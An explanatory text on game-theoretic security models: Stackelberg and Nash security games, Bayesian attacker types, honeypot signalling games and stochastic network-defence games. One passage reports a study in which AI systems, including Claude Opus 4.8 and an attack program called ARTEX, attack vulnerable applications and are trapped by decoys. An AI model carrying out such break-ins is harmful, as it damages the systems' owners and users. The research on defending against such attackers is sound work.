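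The two models called for the same coverage because of a more general result. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied what a defender should do when it can't tell whether the attacker is watching. They proved that, if the attacker strikes one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. They also proved that every Stackelberg strategy is one of these Nash strategies if a guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group.

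Suppose the defender's coverage leaves the attacker with more than the minimum. The defender could then switch to coverage that holds the attacker to the minimum, and reduce it only on the targets the attacker originally liked best, until each is worth just over the minimum to the attacker. The attacker would still choose among those targets, but each would be better protected than it was originally, so the defender would be better off. The original coverage therefore can't have been the best commitment. The condition about groups lets the defender reduce the coverage of some targets without changing the rest.

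A defender who meets the condition can play the Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker is watching or which Nash equilibrium the attacker has in mind. In the ransom example, a demand from one equilibrium and a limit from the other led to disaster, but in these security games any defender strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy from another. If the guards are interchangeable and each protects a single target, the defender nearly always has only one equilibrium strategy.

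The result can fail when guards follow fixed schedules. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, a single patrol visits either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Targets 3 and 4 are worth so little that no attacker would choose them.

| Target | Defender's payoff with guard, without | Attacker's payoff with guard, without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 and 4 (each) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

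The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, which might be a decoy, to one on target 2. When the two sides choose at the same time, the patrol always visits targets 1 and 2, because nobody attacks the others. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender instead commits first to odds the attacker can see, it sends the patrol to targets 1 and 2 only half the time and wastes the other half on targets 3 and 4. Targets 1 and 2 are now worth 3.5 each to the attacker, who chooses target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. The defender can ensure this choice by visiting the first pair slightly less often. It would not need to waste visits on targets 3 and 4 if the patrol could visit target 2 alone.

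Air marshals, the armed officers who travel on passenger flights, have this problem because they must fly tours that end where they started. In principle a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but only if the marshal would sit through a hijacking without intervening and the hijackers believed the marshal would do so.

The result also fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of the paper's examples, one guard protects three targets against two simultaneous attacks. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, so a guard there is of little use once an attack has begun. An attack on target 2 or target 3 loses the defender 3 if that target is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The attacker gets 3 from target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. From each of the other targets, the attacker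 gets 2 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

If the attacker can see the odds, the guard spends two thirds of the time at target 1, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and the defender loses 5. Guarding target 1 helps here only by deterring attacks, and it cannot do that if the attacker cannot see the odds. In that case the guard divides the time between the other two targets, the attacker hits target 1 every time, and the defender loses 12.5.

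Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the Stackelberg strategy is not also a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and fixed schedules covering two or three targets, this happened in fewer than 6% of games, and in none when there were many schedules to choose from. With two or three attacks, it happened in many games under most settings. Random payoffs are a weak guide to real ones, though, because a defender with a decoy or an especially sensitive target has the kind of payoffs that make the two strategies differ.

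*Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the same question to games with a third player, such as an employee who watches the defender and sells what they learn to the attacker. It gives conditions under which the Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide, and a limit on how far apart the strategies can be when they don't.

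The models also differ in what the attacker has to know. An attacker who observes the coverage can respond without knowing the defender's payoffs. In the simultaneous game, the attacker must use those payoffs to work out how likely the defender is to cover each target, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues think is much harder to justify in practice. In both games the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, and may have to guess them if it doesn't know which type of attacker it faces.

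### Large games

In theory, Stackelberg strategies are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The time needed to solve the linear programs for a Stackelberg strategy grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer notes that researchers had found no method with that property for computing a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game, and that they had evidence that none exists.

The trouble is the size of the table. Ten guards can protect 100 targets in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, and a full table needs a row for each. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoid the table by working with the coverages themselves, of which there are only 100. They then have to turn the answer back into instructions for the guards. When any guard can protect any target, this is always possible. In the example with two guards and four targets, the defender can roll a die each morning:

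| Roll | Guards at targets |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 |

Target 1 then has a guard on three of the six rolls, target 2 on two, target 3 on three and target 4 on four, as required.

Schedules can make some coverage plans impossible. If one guard can visit either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, no rota can protect targets 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering target 2. A method that ignores the schedules may therefore produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

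Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, traced the difficulty of computing these strategies to the task of giving each target a weight and assigning guards to protect the greatest total weight. A defender who already knows how likely the attacker is to choose each target faces this problem. Xu proved that if a computer can do this task quickly for a given set of guards and schedules, it can also quickly find the minimax, Stackelberg and best or worst Nash strategies, and that if it can quickly find any of those, it can quickly do the task. So none of the three kinds of strategy is fundamentally harder to compute than the others in these games, and the difficulty depends on the constraints on the guards.

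| Setting | Constraint on the guards | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints | Each protects any one target | Pick the largest weights |
| Police from several stations | Each protects only targets near the station | Match guards to targets |
| Boats escorting ferries | Each can travel only so far in a given time | Route a flow through a network |
| Air marshals | Each protects all the flights on a tour | Cover the most weight with a few groups |
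| Passenger screening | Each passenger needs several machines at once | Pack passengers into limited capacity |

Fast methods exist for the first three problems, but nobody knows one that always gives the exact answer for the general form of the last two.

Programs that solve large games rarely list every possible assignment. Many start with a small game, as Lin and colleagues did with their sensors, and repeatedly add the missing assignment that would help the defender most. This works because a good defence needs few assignments. Xu shows that with n targets, the defender can always reach its minimax payoff by mixing at most n + 1 assignments, however many are possible. Finding each new assignment requires solving the weighting task, so this approach helps most where that task is manageable.

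Sinha and colleagues describe other shortcuts. A program can ignore the schedules, compute the ideal coverage and then adjust it to fit them, or it can merge similar actions and solve a smaller game with some loss of accuracy. Shortcuts are needed because some games are very large. In a model of passenger screening at American airports, the defender has more than 10³³ strategies, and in one of road networks, the attacker has about 10¹⁸.

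### Does the attacker really see the odds?

The Stackelberg model assumes an unusually well-informed attacker who knows the exact probability of meeting a guard at every target. Some evidence supports this assumption. Korzhyk and colleagues cite studies showing that terrorists plan with some sophistication, and a terrorist manual according to which much of the information for planning attacks comes from public sources. But surveillance takes time and risks discovery, and plainclothes officers are hard to count. Xu notes that malicious software typically doesn't study a system's past behaviour, which is why researchers often model it with a simultaneous game.

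Even a patient attacker sees only a sample of the guard's placements. With the guard at C 6% of the time, someone who watches C for ten days has a 55% chance of never seeing a guard there. Such errors don't hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, but they matter when the defender is trying to steer the attacker to a particular target. The defender who loses 20 at A and only 1 at C made C only slightly more attractive to the attacker. If the attacker misjudges the odds and goes to A instead, the defender loses 9.4 on average rather than 0.94.

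The defender can steer the attacker toward C more reliably by leaving it unguarded. The attacker's expected payoff is then 4.44 at A or B and 5 at C, a difference that an attacker is more likely to notice. The defender's loss from an attack on C rises only from 0.94 to 1. The exact strong Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore rather fragile in practice, but a defender can often make it more robust with only a small increase in expected loss.

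In 1995, the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether committing to a fixed action gives a leader any advantage when the follower observes that action imperfectly. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the debate that followed showed that a leader keeps its advantage if it commits to a mixed strategy.

Korzhyk and colleagues model a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. The attacker sees the defender's odds with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. If that probability is 1, the model is a Stackelberg game, and if it is 0, a simultaneous one. A strategy that is right for both games is also an equilibrium strategy for every probability in between. If no strategy is right for both, the defender has to weigh the two cases. In the decoy example, patrolling the first pair half the time earns 9.5 against an attacker who sees the odds. It earns −2.5 against an attacker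 who doesn't see them and attacks target 2 because he believes the patrol is always at the first pair. Always patrolling the first pair earns −2 in both cases, so the half-time patrol is better if more than one attacker in 24 is watching. The threshold would be higher with less lopsided payoffs, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how many attackers watch.

The defender must also stick to the odds it committed to. A defender that knows the attacker is heading for C will be tempted to post the guard there. If it gives in often enough for the attacker to notice, A and B lose their protection and the attacker goes to one of them instead. Letting a computer draw each day's assignment reduces the temptation.

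In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. In a randomized patrol, the odds are like the cipher and each day's draw is like the key. With targets worth 10, 8 and 5, the guard limits the attacker's average gain to 4.71 even if the odds are public. But if the attacker learns each day's draw before striking, the average gain rises to 8.94, because the attacker gets 8 when the guard is at A, the target worth 10, and 10 otherwise. The defender would then do better to keep the guard openly at A every day, which limits the gain to 8.

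Keeping the odds secret can still help against an attacker who guesses badly. If every attacker chose the most valuable target, A, a guard who never left A would stop them all, but this defence would fail once an attacker looked at B. Kerckhoffs asked only that disclosure do no harm, but disclosure can also help. The defender with a sensitive target and two possible attacks loses 5 when the attacker knows the odds and 12.5 when the attacker doesn't, so this defender has good reason to publish them.

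## What if each side hides who it is or what it has?

A defender needs to know what the attacker wants to work out which odds to publish. The hospital with an intruder on its network doesn't know whether it faces a thief after patient records or a gang after a ransom. The intruder, in turn, may not know whether the next machine it breaks into is a decoy.

### Types and beliefs

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi found a way to turn this kind of uncertainty into an ordinary game. Chance first picks the attacker's type, and only the attacker learns the result. Both sides know the probability of each type, and these probabilities are the defender's prior beliefs.

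In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of attacker makes a best response to the defence, and the defence is a best response to the whole mixture of types. If type *t* has probability p(t) and chooses attack a(t), the defence *d* must satisfy

Σ p(t) u(d, a(t), t) ≥ Σ p(t) u(d′, a(t), t) for every other defence d′,

where both sums run over all types. The condition for each type of attacker is the same as in a Nash equilibrium.

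Players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule when they see evidence. Suppose the hospital thinks a thief and a gang equally likely, and then notices the intruder scanning the backup server. Gangs like to destroy backups so that the victim has to pay. If 80% of gangs scan that server and only 20% of thieves do, the probability that the intruder is a gang rises to

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

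A thief who knows how the hospital reasons might scan the backups to pass for a gang. If thieves scanned backups as often as gangs do, the hospital would learn nothing from a scan, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

### Planning for several attackers at once

Suppose the hospital has one analyst, who can watch one system at a time. The intruder knows how the analyst divides the day among the systems, but not which one the analyst is watching now. The intruder gains nothing by attacking a watched system, and the hospital loses whatever the intruder gains.

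| Gain from an unwatched system | Records | Backups | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thief** | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| **Gang** | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Against a thief alone, the analyst should spend two thirds of the time on records and one third on email, which makes either target worth 2 to the thief. Against a gang alone, the analyst should use the same split, with backups in place of records. If the two types are equally likely, both plans do badly.

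| Share of time on records, backups, email | Loss to a thief | Loss to a gang | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 (best against a thief) | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0, 2/3, 1/3 (best against a gang) | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (best against both) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best plan ignores email, although the best plan against either type alone spends a third of the time there. Each intruder prefers their favourite system to email until the analyst covers that favourite half the time, so watching email before then stops nobody. Covering each favourite half the time takes the whole day. The hospital would split the time equally among the systems if it averaged the two types into a single intruder who valued every system at 3, but neither type has those values.

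The half-and-half plan remains best as long as the probability of a thief is between 25% and 75%. After the scan of the backup server, the hospital is 80% sure it faces a gang, so it switches to the plan for a gang and leaves the records unwatched. A thief who scanned the backups to cause this switch now gains 6 instead of 3.

A Bayesian Stackelberg game is a Stackelberg game with several types of follower. These games are hard to solve because the number of possible responses multiplies with each added type. Harsanyi's method merges the types into one attacker, whose strategy specifies an attack for every type. The hospital's game has 3 × 3 = 9 such strategies, so solving a linear program for each would take nine programs. With 14 types, it would take about 4.8 million.

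Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid the merger with a method called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver). It solves a single integer program, which is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let x(i) be the probability of defence *i*, and let q(t, j) be 1 if type *t* chooses attack *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The payoffs are R(t, i, j) for the defender and C(t, i, j) for the attacker, and b(t) is the most that type *t* can get. The program is to

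maximize Σ p(t) x(i) q(t, j) R(t, i, j) over all types, defences and attacks, subject to

- the probabilities x(i) adding up to 1;
- each type choosing exactly one attack;
- 0 ≤ b(t) − Σ x(i) C(t, i, j) ≤ M(1 − q(t, j)) for every type and attack, with the sum running over the defences.

The middle of the last line is how much type *t* would lose by choosing attack *j* instead of its best attack. *M* is a very large number. If type *t* chooses *j*, the right-hand side is zero, so *j* must be a best response. If it doesn't, the right-hand side is so large that the condition has no effect. The program still multiplies two unknowns, x(i) and q(t, j). DOBSS replaces each product with one new variable so that standard software can solve the program. The hospital's program has six yes-or-no variables, and with 14 types it would have 42.

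Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on random games in which a guard patrols two houses at a time and the robber may be any of up to 14 types. With two houses and 14 types, the methods that merge the types took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than a tenth of a second. With four houses, those methods could handle only five types within half an hour, while DOBSS handled 14 in under seven minutes. The problem is NP-hard, and DOBSS's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of types, but it was fast enough to become the core of ARMOR, a scheduling system for Los Angeles International Airport.

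### Decoys and signals

Defenders can hide information too. A honeypot is a decoy machine that looks like part of the network but does no real work. An intruder who attacks one wastes effort and reveals their presence and methods.

Researchers often model honeypots as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other sees the message and then acts. The defender knows which hosts are real and decides how each one looks, and the attacker decides whether to attack a host after seeing how it looks. In a separating equilibrium, the attacker can tell real hosts from decoys by their appearance. In a pooling equilibrium they look the same, so the attacker has to rely on prior beliefs about how many hosts are decoys. In a partly separating equilibrium, a host's appearance gives the attacker some information but not certainty. In all three, the attacker's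 beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes a model by Carroll and Grosu in which disguises cost nothing. The model has no separating equilibrium, in which a host's appearance would reveal whether it is real. If attackers trusted appearances, the defender would make its real hosts look like decoys to protect them, and its decoys look real to attract attacks. Çeker and colleagues later added a cost for each disguise, and separating equilibria appeared in some cases because a disguise can cost the defender more than it is worth.

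### How many decoys are enough?

Suppose real hosts and decoys look identical. The attacker gains 4 from attacking a real host and loses 6 from attacking a decoy. If a share *h* of the hosts are decoys, an attack yields on average

4(1 − h) − 6h = 4 − 10h,

which is negative once *h* is above 0.4. A defender with 60 real hosts therefore needs more than 40 decoys to keep this attacker away. *Deception by Design* (2015) gives the general condition: attacking pays if the share of real hosts times the gain exceeds the share of decoys times the loss. The inspection game had the same gain and penalty and the same 40%, because hitting a decoy has the same effect on the attacker as an inspection. But decoys stay in place when the attacks stop, whereas the inspector in that game cut back.

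Real hosts often can't change how they look, because their work determines how busy they are. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a network in which only the decoys can choose whether to look busy or quiet. In the example below, the payoffs are invented and half of the real hosts are busy.

| Payoff from an attack | Quiet real host | Busy real host | Quiet decoy | Busy decoy |
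|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | 4 | 12 | −6 | −8 |
| **Defender** | −5 | −13 | 5 | 7 |

Running a decoy costs the defender 2, plus 1 more if it is to look busy. The equilibrium depends on the number of decoys.

| Decoys | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 for every 4 real hosts | Attacks everything |
| More than that, but fewer than 13 for every 12 | Attacks all quiet hosts and 86% of busy ones |
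| More than 13 for every 12 | Attacks no quiet hosts and 14% of busy ones |

Some attacks remain no matter how many decoys there are, because if nobody attacked busy-looking hosts, the defender would stop spending resources to make decoys look busy. Xu and colleagues show that the best number of decoys is always at one of the two thresholds. In this example, it is just over 13 for every 12 real hosts. The defender then loses about 3.1 per real host, compared with 9 with no decoys.

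### When the attacker can test a host

Now suppose the attacker in the simpler case can pay 1 to find out for certain whether a host is a decoy. It then attacks only real hosts and gains an average of 4(1 − h) − 1 per host tested. This is positive until decoys make up 75% of the network, so the defender now needs three decoys for every real host, up from two for every three real hosts. If fewer than one host in six is a decoy, the attacker gains more by attacking without testing. Testing is never worthwhile if it costs 2.4 or more, so a defender may do better to make its decoys more convincing than to add more.

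Real tests make mistakes. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) considers a detector that recognizes 90% of decoys but also flags 30% of real hosts. If the attacker pays 1 to use such a detector and attacks only the hosts it doesn't flag, each test yields

4 × 0.7(1 − h) − 6 × 0.1h − 1 = 1.8 − 3.4h,

and 53% decoys are enough to keep the attacker away. For simpler honeypots, testing can be cheap and accurate. Vetterl and Clayton, whom *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites, showed that attackers can recognize these from differences in how they implement network protocols.

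According to Pawlick and colleagues, the ability to detect honeypots always helps the attacker in this kind of model, and sometimes helps the defender too. One possible reason is that a cautious attacker is more willing to attack when it has a detector. Some of those attacks will still hit honeypots, and the defender may value what it learns from them enough to accept the damage from the others.

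### Other kinds of deception

Pawlick and colleagues surveyed 24 papers on defensive deception and sorted them into six kinds.

| Kind | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Hide the truth by adding noise to it | A phone reports a slightly wrong location |
| Moving target defence | Hide the truth by changing the system | A company keeps moving its intrusion detectors |
| Obfuscation | Hide the truth among false data | A browser sends random searches along with real ones |
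| Mixing | Hide the truth by swapping with others | Cars exchange identifiers at a junction |
| Honey-x | Create a false belief once | A decoy server or a fake user account |
| Attacker engagement | Create false beliefs over time | A defender watches an intruder before ejecting them |

The papers on hiding the truth mostly used simultaneous or Stackelberg games. Papers on honeypots, where the attacker's beliefs matter most, more often used signalling games. A model of attacker engagement needs many steps and hidden states.

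### Recent tests

*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) extends the DOBSS program to several attackers at once and tests it in simulations. An attacker's type consists of a target and a skill level, and the skill level determines the techniques the attacker can use to move between machines. The defender starts by treating all types as equally likely. After each round, the defender rules out any type that could not have made the observed moves and places the honeypots again.

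Park and Dagher tried seven pairs of attackers in a network of 15 machines. In every pair, both attackers failed from the third round onward, and most failed sooner. Highly skilled attackers tended to last longest because they had more routes to choose from. In a network of 100 machines, the method protected the defender better than placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines, though it sometimes did worse when there was only one honeypot. Park and Dagher attribute this to the first round, when the defender has no information about the attackers and can easily put a single honeypot in the wrong place. The method could also handle networks of 500 machines.

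But these attackers were easy to learn about because they always took the easiest route to a fixed target and never tried to mislead the defender. A skilled attacker could pass for an unskilled one by using only basic techniques at first, as the thief did when scanning the backups.

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys against AI systems attacking real software with known vulnerabilities. Before each attack, a language model read the application's code and planned fake pages and passwords for it. The system treated any visitor who used a decoy, or who sent an attack to a spot the model had predicted, as a confirmed attacker. From then on, a router sent all of that visitor's requests to an isolated copy of the application.

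| Attacker and tasks | Break-ins without decoys | Break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Nine of its runs with decoys on the 40 tasks were invalid or never took place, but ARTEX did not break into the real target in any recorded run, valid or not. In about half of its runs with decoys, it broke into only the copy. It also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, including five in which it had recognized another item as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret.

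The decoys in this test exposed attackers rather than deterring them. That may suit automated attackers, who probably lose little by hitting a decoy. If that loss fell from 6 to 1 in the simple example, the defender would need 80% decoys to deter an attack. Roh and colleagues did not compare their system with one that simply blocks a confirmed attacker, so it is unclear how much the copy adds. The router also treated all of an attacker's requests as coming from one visitor, but a real attacker could change address after getting caught and start again.

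Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been testing decoys and other cyber-deception tactics in working organizations. Woollacott reports in ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* that 121 organizations and 14 suppliers took part and that the results so far are positive. But badly configured decoys can miss attacks, give defenders false confidence and even help intruders get in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

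### When beliefs are wrong

A wrong prior does not always matter. The hospital chooses the half-and-half plan whether it thinks the chance of a thief is 30% or 70%, and that plan loses 3 to either type. The hospital loses more when it is overconfident. If it is 90% sure of a thief and a gang turns up, it loses 6. Repeated attacks can correct a prior that is too high or too low, but under Bayes' rule a type with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If the hospital never listed a spammer who values email at 6 as a possible attacker, the half-and-half plan leaves email open every day.

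Making 40% of targets decoys deters only an attacker who knows about them. An attacker who suspects nothing attacks every target, and 40% of those attacks hit decoys. Keeping the decoys secret is better for the defender than announcing them only if the defender gains more than 1.5 times as much from each trapped attack as it loses from each successful one.

If only 10% of hosts are decoys, an attacker who knows this still gains 3 per attack, so announcing the decoys shouldn't deter anyone. But attackers who hear that a company has decoys may overestimate how many there are. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 90% of organizations prefer not to advertise their use of deception, although there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company is running honeypots.

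### Legitimate users

Most of these models include only a defender and an attacker, but employees and customers also use the network. An employee who opens a decoy file by mistake sets off a false alarm. If the router in Roh and colleagues' system misclassified a customer as an attacker, the customer would stay in the fake copy of the application, because the router never moves anyone back. Anything the customer saved there would be missing from the real application.

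To check for such mistakes, Roh and colleagues ran a harmless program that followed links around each site. The router never confirmed it as an attacker in 117 runs. Even if the runs were independent, though, the error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 visitors a day would send 250 of them to the copy. The program also never logged in, searched or uploaded anything, as real customers do. Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some false positives and to keep a way of releasing people from the copy.

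A modeller can include the harm each decoy does to users in the defender's loss. In the example with busy and quiet hosts, if every decoy also wasted 2 units of employees' time, the defender's loss would rise from 3.1 to 5.3 per real host. That is still less than the loss of 9 without decoys, but a defender who left the employees out would underestimate the loss by more than 40%.

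## What changes when an attack takes many steps?

Intruders usually enter one machine, spread to others and only then steal something, and the defender may be able to intervene at each stage.

### Working backwards

Suppose an intruder must break into an employee's laptop and then spread to a file server to steal the files there. The intruder spends 1 on breaking in and 1 on spreading, and gains 10 from stealing the files. The company can isolate the laptop once the intruder is on it, losing 2 in work, or shut down the server once the intruder has reached it, losing 6. It loses 20 if the files are stolen. Each side sees every move the other makes.

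Game theorists call such a tree of possible moves a game in extensive form. They solve it by backward induction, which starts from the last decision:

- An intruder on a running server steals the files, because they are worth 10.
- The company therefore shuts down the server if the intruder reaches it, because 6 is less than 20.
- An intruder on the laptop therefore doesn't spread, because that would cost 1 and gain nothing.
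- The company therefore has no need to isolate the laptop.
- The intruder therefore stays out.

The company loses nothing, but only because it really would shut down the server. Suppose instead that the defender is a hospital whose wards depend on the server, so a shutdown would mean a loss of 30. In one Nash equilibrium, the hospital threatens a shutdown anyway, and the intruder believes the threat and stays out. Backward induction rules this out, because once the intruder is on the server, the hospital would rather lose 20 than shut it down and lose 30. The hospital has to rely on isolating the laptop, a loss small enough that the intruder expects the hospital to accept it. If the hospital couldn't isolate the laptop, it could install an automatic shutdown that nobody can override and let the intruder know. This is a binding commitment like a Stackelberg leader's, but the hospital would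 then lose 30 with every false alarm.

A game tree grows quickly with the number of moves. With three options at each of 20 moves, it has about 3.5 billion endings, many of which are the same situation reached by making the moves in a different order. Some attacks also have no last move to work backward from, because the intruder can come back after the defender has cleaned the machine.

### Stochastic games

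Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, replaced the tree with a set of states that the players can visit again and again. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. At each step of a zero-sum stochastic game:

- the game is in a state *s*, such as a list of the machines the intruder controls;
- the attacker chooses an action *a* and the defender an action *d* at the same time;
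- the attacker gains r(s, a, d) and the defender loses the same amount;
- the game moves to state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a, d).

A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff tomorrow counts compared with the same payoff today. A factor of 0.9 could mean that the contest has a 10% chance of ending each day.

Shapley's recursion gives the value of each state, which is what the attacker can expect to gain from that point on:

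V(s) = val[ r(s, a, d) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, d) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and "val" is the minimax value of a one-shot game with one entry for each pair of actions. Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describes this step as playing the game once and adding the evaluation of the new state to the payoff. Since *V* appears on both sides, the usual method is to start by setting every future value to zero, solve the one-shot games, put the answers back in on the right and repeat. Each round looks one day further ahead.

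Suppose a company's only analyst can watch one place at a time, and its system is either clean or compromised. The attacker and the company both know which.

| State | Attacker's move | If the analyst is watching | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | Deface the website | Gains 0, stays clean | Gains 2, stays clean |
| **Clean** | Break in through the login page | Gains 0, stays clean | Gains 0, becomes compromised |
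| **Compromised** | Steal file A | Gains 0, becomes clean | Gains 10, stays compromised |
| **Compromised** | Steal file B | Gains 0, becomes clean | Gains 5, stays compromised |

The first round counts only today's payoffs. The compromised state is then the guard's game with targets worth 10 and 5, so the analyst watches file A two thirds of the time and the value is 10/3. In the clean state, a break-in gains the attacker nothing today, so the analyst always watches the website and the value is 0.

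In the second round, ending today in the compromised state is worth 0.9 × 10/3 = 3 to the attacker. An unwatched break-in is therefore worth 3, more than the 2 from defacing the website. If the analyst watches the login page with probability *y*, the two attacks are equally good when

2y = 3(1 − y), which gives y = 0.6 and a value of 1.2.

In the compromised state, an unwatched theft now also lets the attacker stay for another day. File A is worth 10 + 3 = 13 and file B is worth 5 + 3 = 8. If the analyst watches A with probability *p*, then

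13(1 − p) = 8p, which gives p = 13/21 and a value of 104/21, or about 4.95.

| | Value when clean | Value when compromised | Time at login page | Time at file A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 0 | 3.33 | 0% | 67% |
| **Round 2** | 1.2 | 4.95 | 60% | 62% |
| **Limit** | 12.8 | 16.8 | 64% | 61% |

Looking just one day ahead makes the analyst spend most of the day watching the login page instead of the website, even though a break-in does no immediate damage. The values take much longer to settle than the strategies. Each round is guaranteed to shrink the largest error in the values by at least a tenth, so getting both within 0.1 of the limit could take about 50 rounds. But the analyst's odds depend only on the difference between the two values, which is 3.33 after one round, 3.75 after two and 3.97 in the limit.

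At the limit, neither side can gain by considering the date or the history, so each can use a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink later proved that general-sum games with any number of players also have equilibria in stationary strategies. However, a game may have several such equilibria, just as one-shot games can have several equilibria.

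### Lye and Wing's network

*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002) uses a general-sum stochastic game to model a small network with a public web server, a private file server and a private workstation. A state records the software on each machine, whether an intruder has taken over an account or damaged data, and how much traffic each link carries. There are about four billion possible states, but Lye and Wing kept only the 18 relevant to three attacks: defacing the website, flooding the network from inside and stealing data.

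Each side has up to three actions in each state, including doing nothing. The attacker might install a sniffer, a program that collects passwords from network traffic, and the administrator might remove the account the attacker is using. Lye and Wing measured payoffs mainly in minutes of the administrator's recovery time, partly on the advice of a university network manager. The attacker gets a payoff of 99 for defacing the website and 999 for stealing data. Lye and Wing chose the transition probabilities by intuition.

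Their program took about 45 minutes to find an equilibrium. There may be others.

| State | Attacker's expected gain | Administrator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 210 | 207 |
| Sniffer on the web server | 716 | 715 |
| Sniffer on the web server, with a detector | 148 | 185 |
| Intruder controls the file server or workstation | 1,066 | 1,049 |
| Data already stolen | 94 | 74 |

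The most dangerous states are those just before a theft. Values are low after the theft because they count only the damage still to come. The table also gives a rough idea of a sniffer detector's value. Installing one takes 10 minutes, and having one when a sniffer appears reduces the expected loss by 530. When the administrator notices the unusual traffic that precedes this attack, the equilibrium strategy is always to install the detector.

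Lye and Wing's advice is less convincing for a web server that an intruder has just taken over. The administrator's equilibrium strategy there is to remove the intruder's account with probability 0.67, install a detector with probability 0.19 and otherwise do nothing. Lye and Wing conclude that the administrator should remove the account at once rather than keep playing with the attacker. But in equilibrium every action in the mixture is equally good, so the higher probability doesn't make removal the better choice. They also set aside inaction when interpreting the attacker's strategy, although the attacker does nothing 57% of the time.

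They discussed the results with a university network manager, who found them useful, but they did not test the strategies on a working network.

### When the defender sees only alerts

Lye and Wing modeled hidden break-ins by giving the administrator no actions in the states where they occur. In the other states, the administrator's strategy depends on knowing what the intruder has done so far. Real administrators have to infer this from alerts, and a model that includes this inference is a partially observable stochastic game.

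Suppose the analyst spent yesterday on the website and thinks there is a 40% chance that someone got in through the login page. The alarm goes off on 70% of days when the system is compromised and on 10% of days when it is clean. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is compromised rises to 82% after an alarm and falls to 18% after a quiet day. If the analyst loses 2 by reinstalling the system and 10 by leaving an intruder in place, the analyst should reinstall whenever the probability is above 20%.

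The defender's strategy now has to cover every possible belief, not just every state. A belief is one number between 0 and 1 when there are two states, but 17 numbers when there are 18. Beliefs also depend on the attacker's strategy. The 40%, for example, came from a guess about what the attacker was doing. If the attacker can't see the alerts, it has to guess what the defender believes, the defender has to allow for that guess, and so on. According to Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, many problems about these games are undecidable even with discounting, which means no algorithm can solve every case.

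Horák and colleagues avoid the endless guessing by assuming that the attacker sees everything, including the true state, the alerts and the defender's past actions. Only the defender is uncertain, and the attacker can work out exactly what the defender believes. This one-sided model is cautious, because a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff against an all-seeing attacker guarantees at least as much against one who sees less. But the model can also lead a defender to spend too much on defending against an attacker who knows little more than the defender does.

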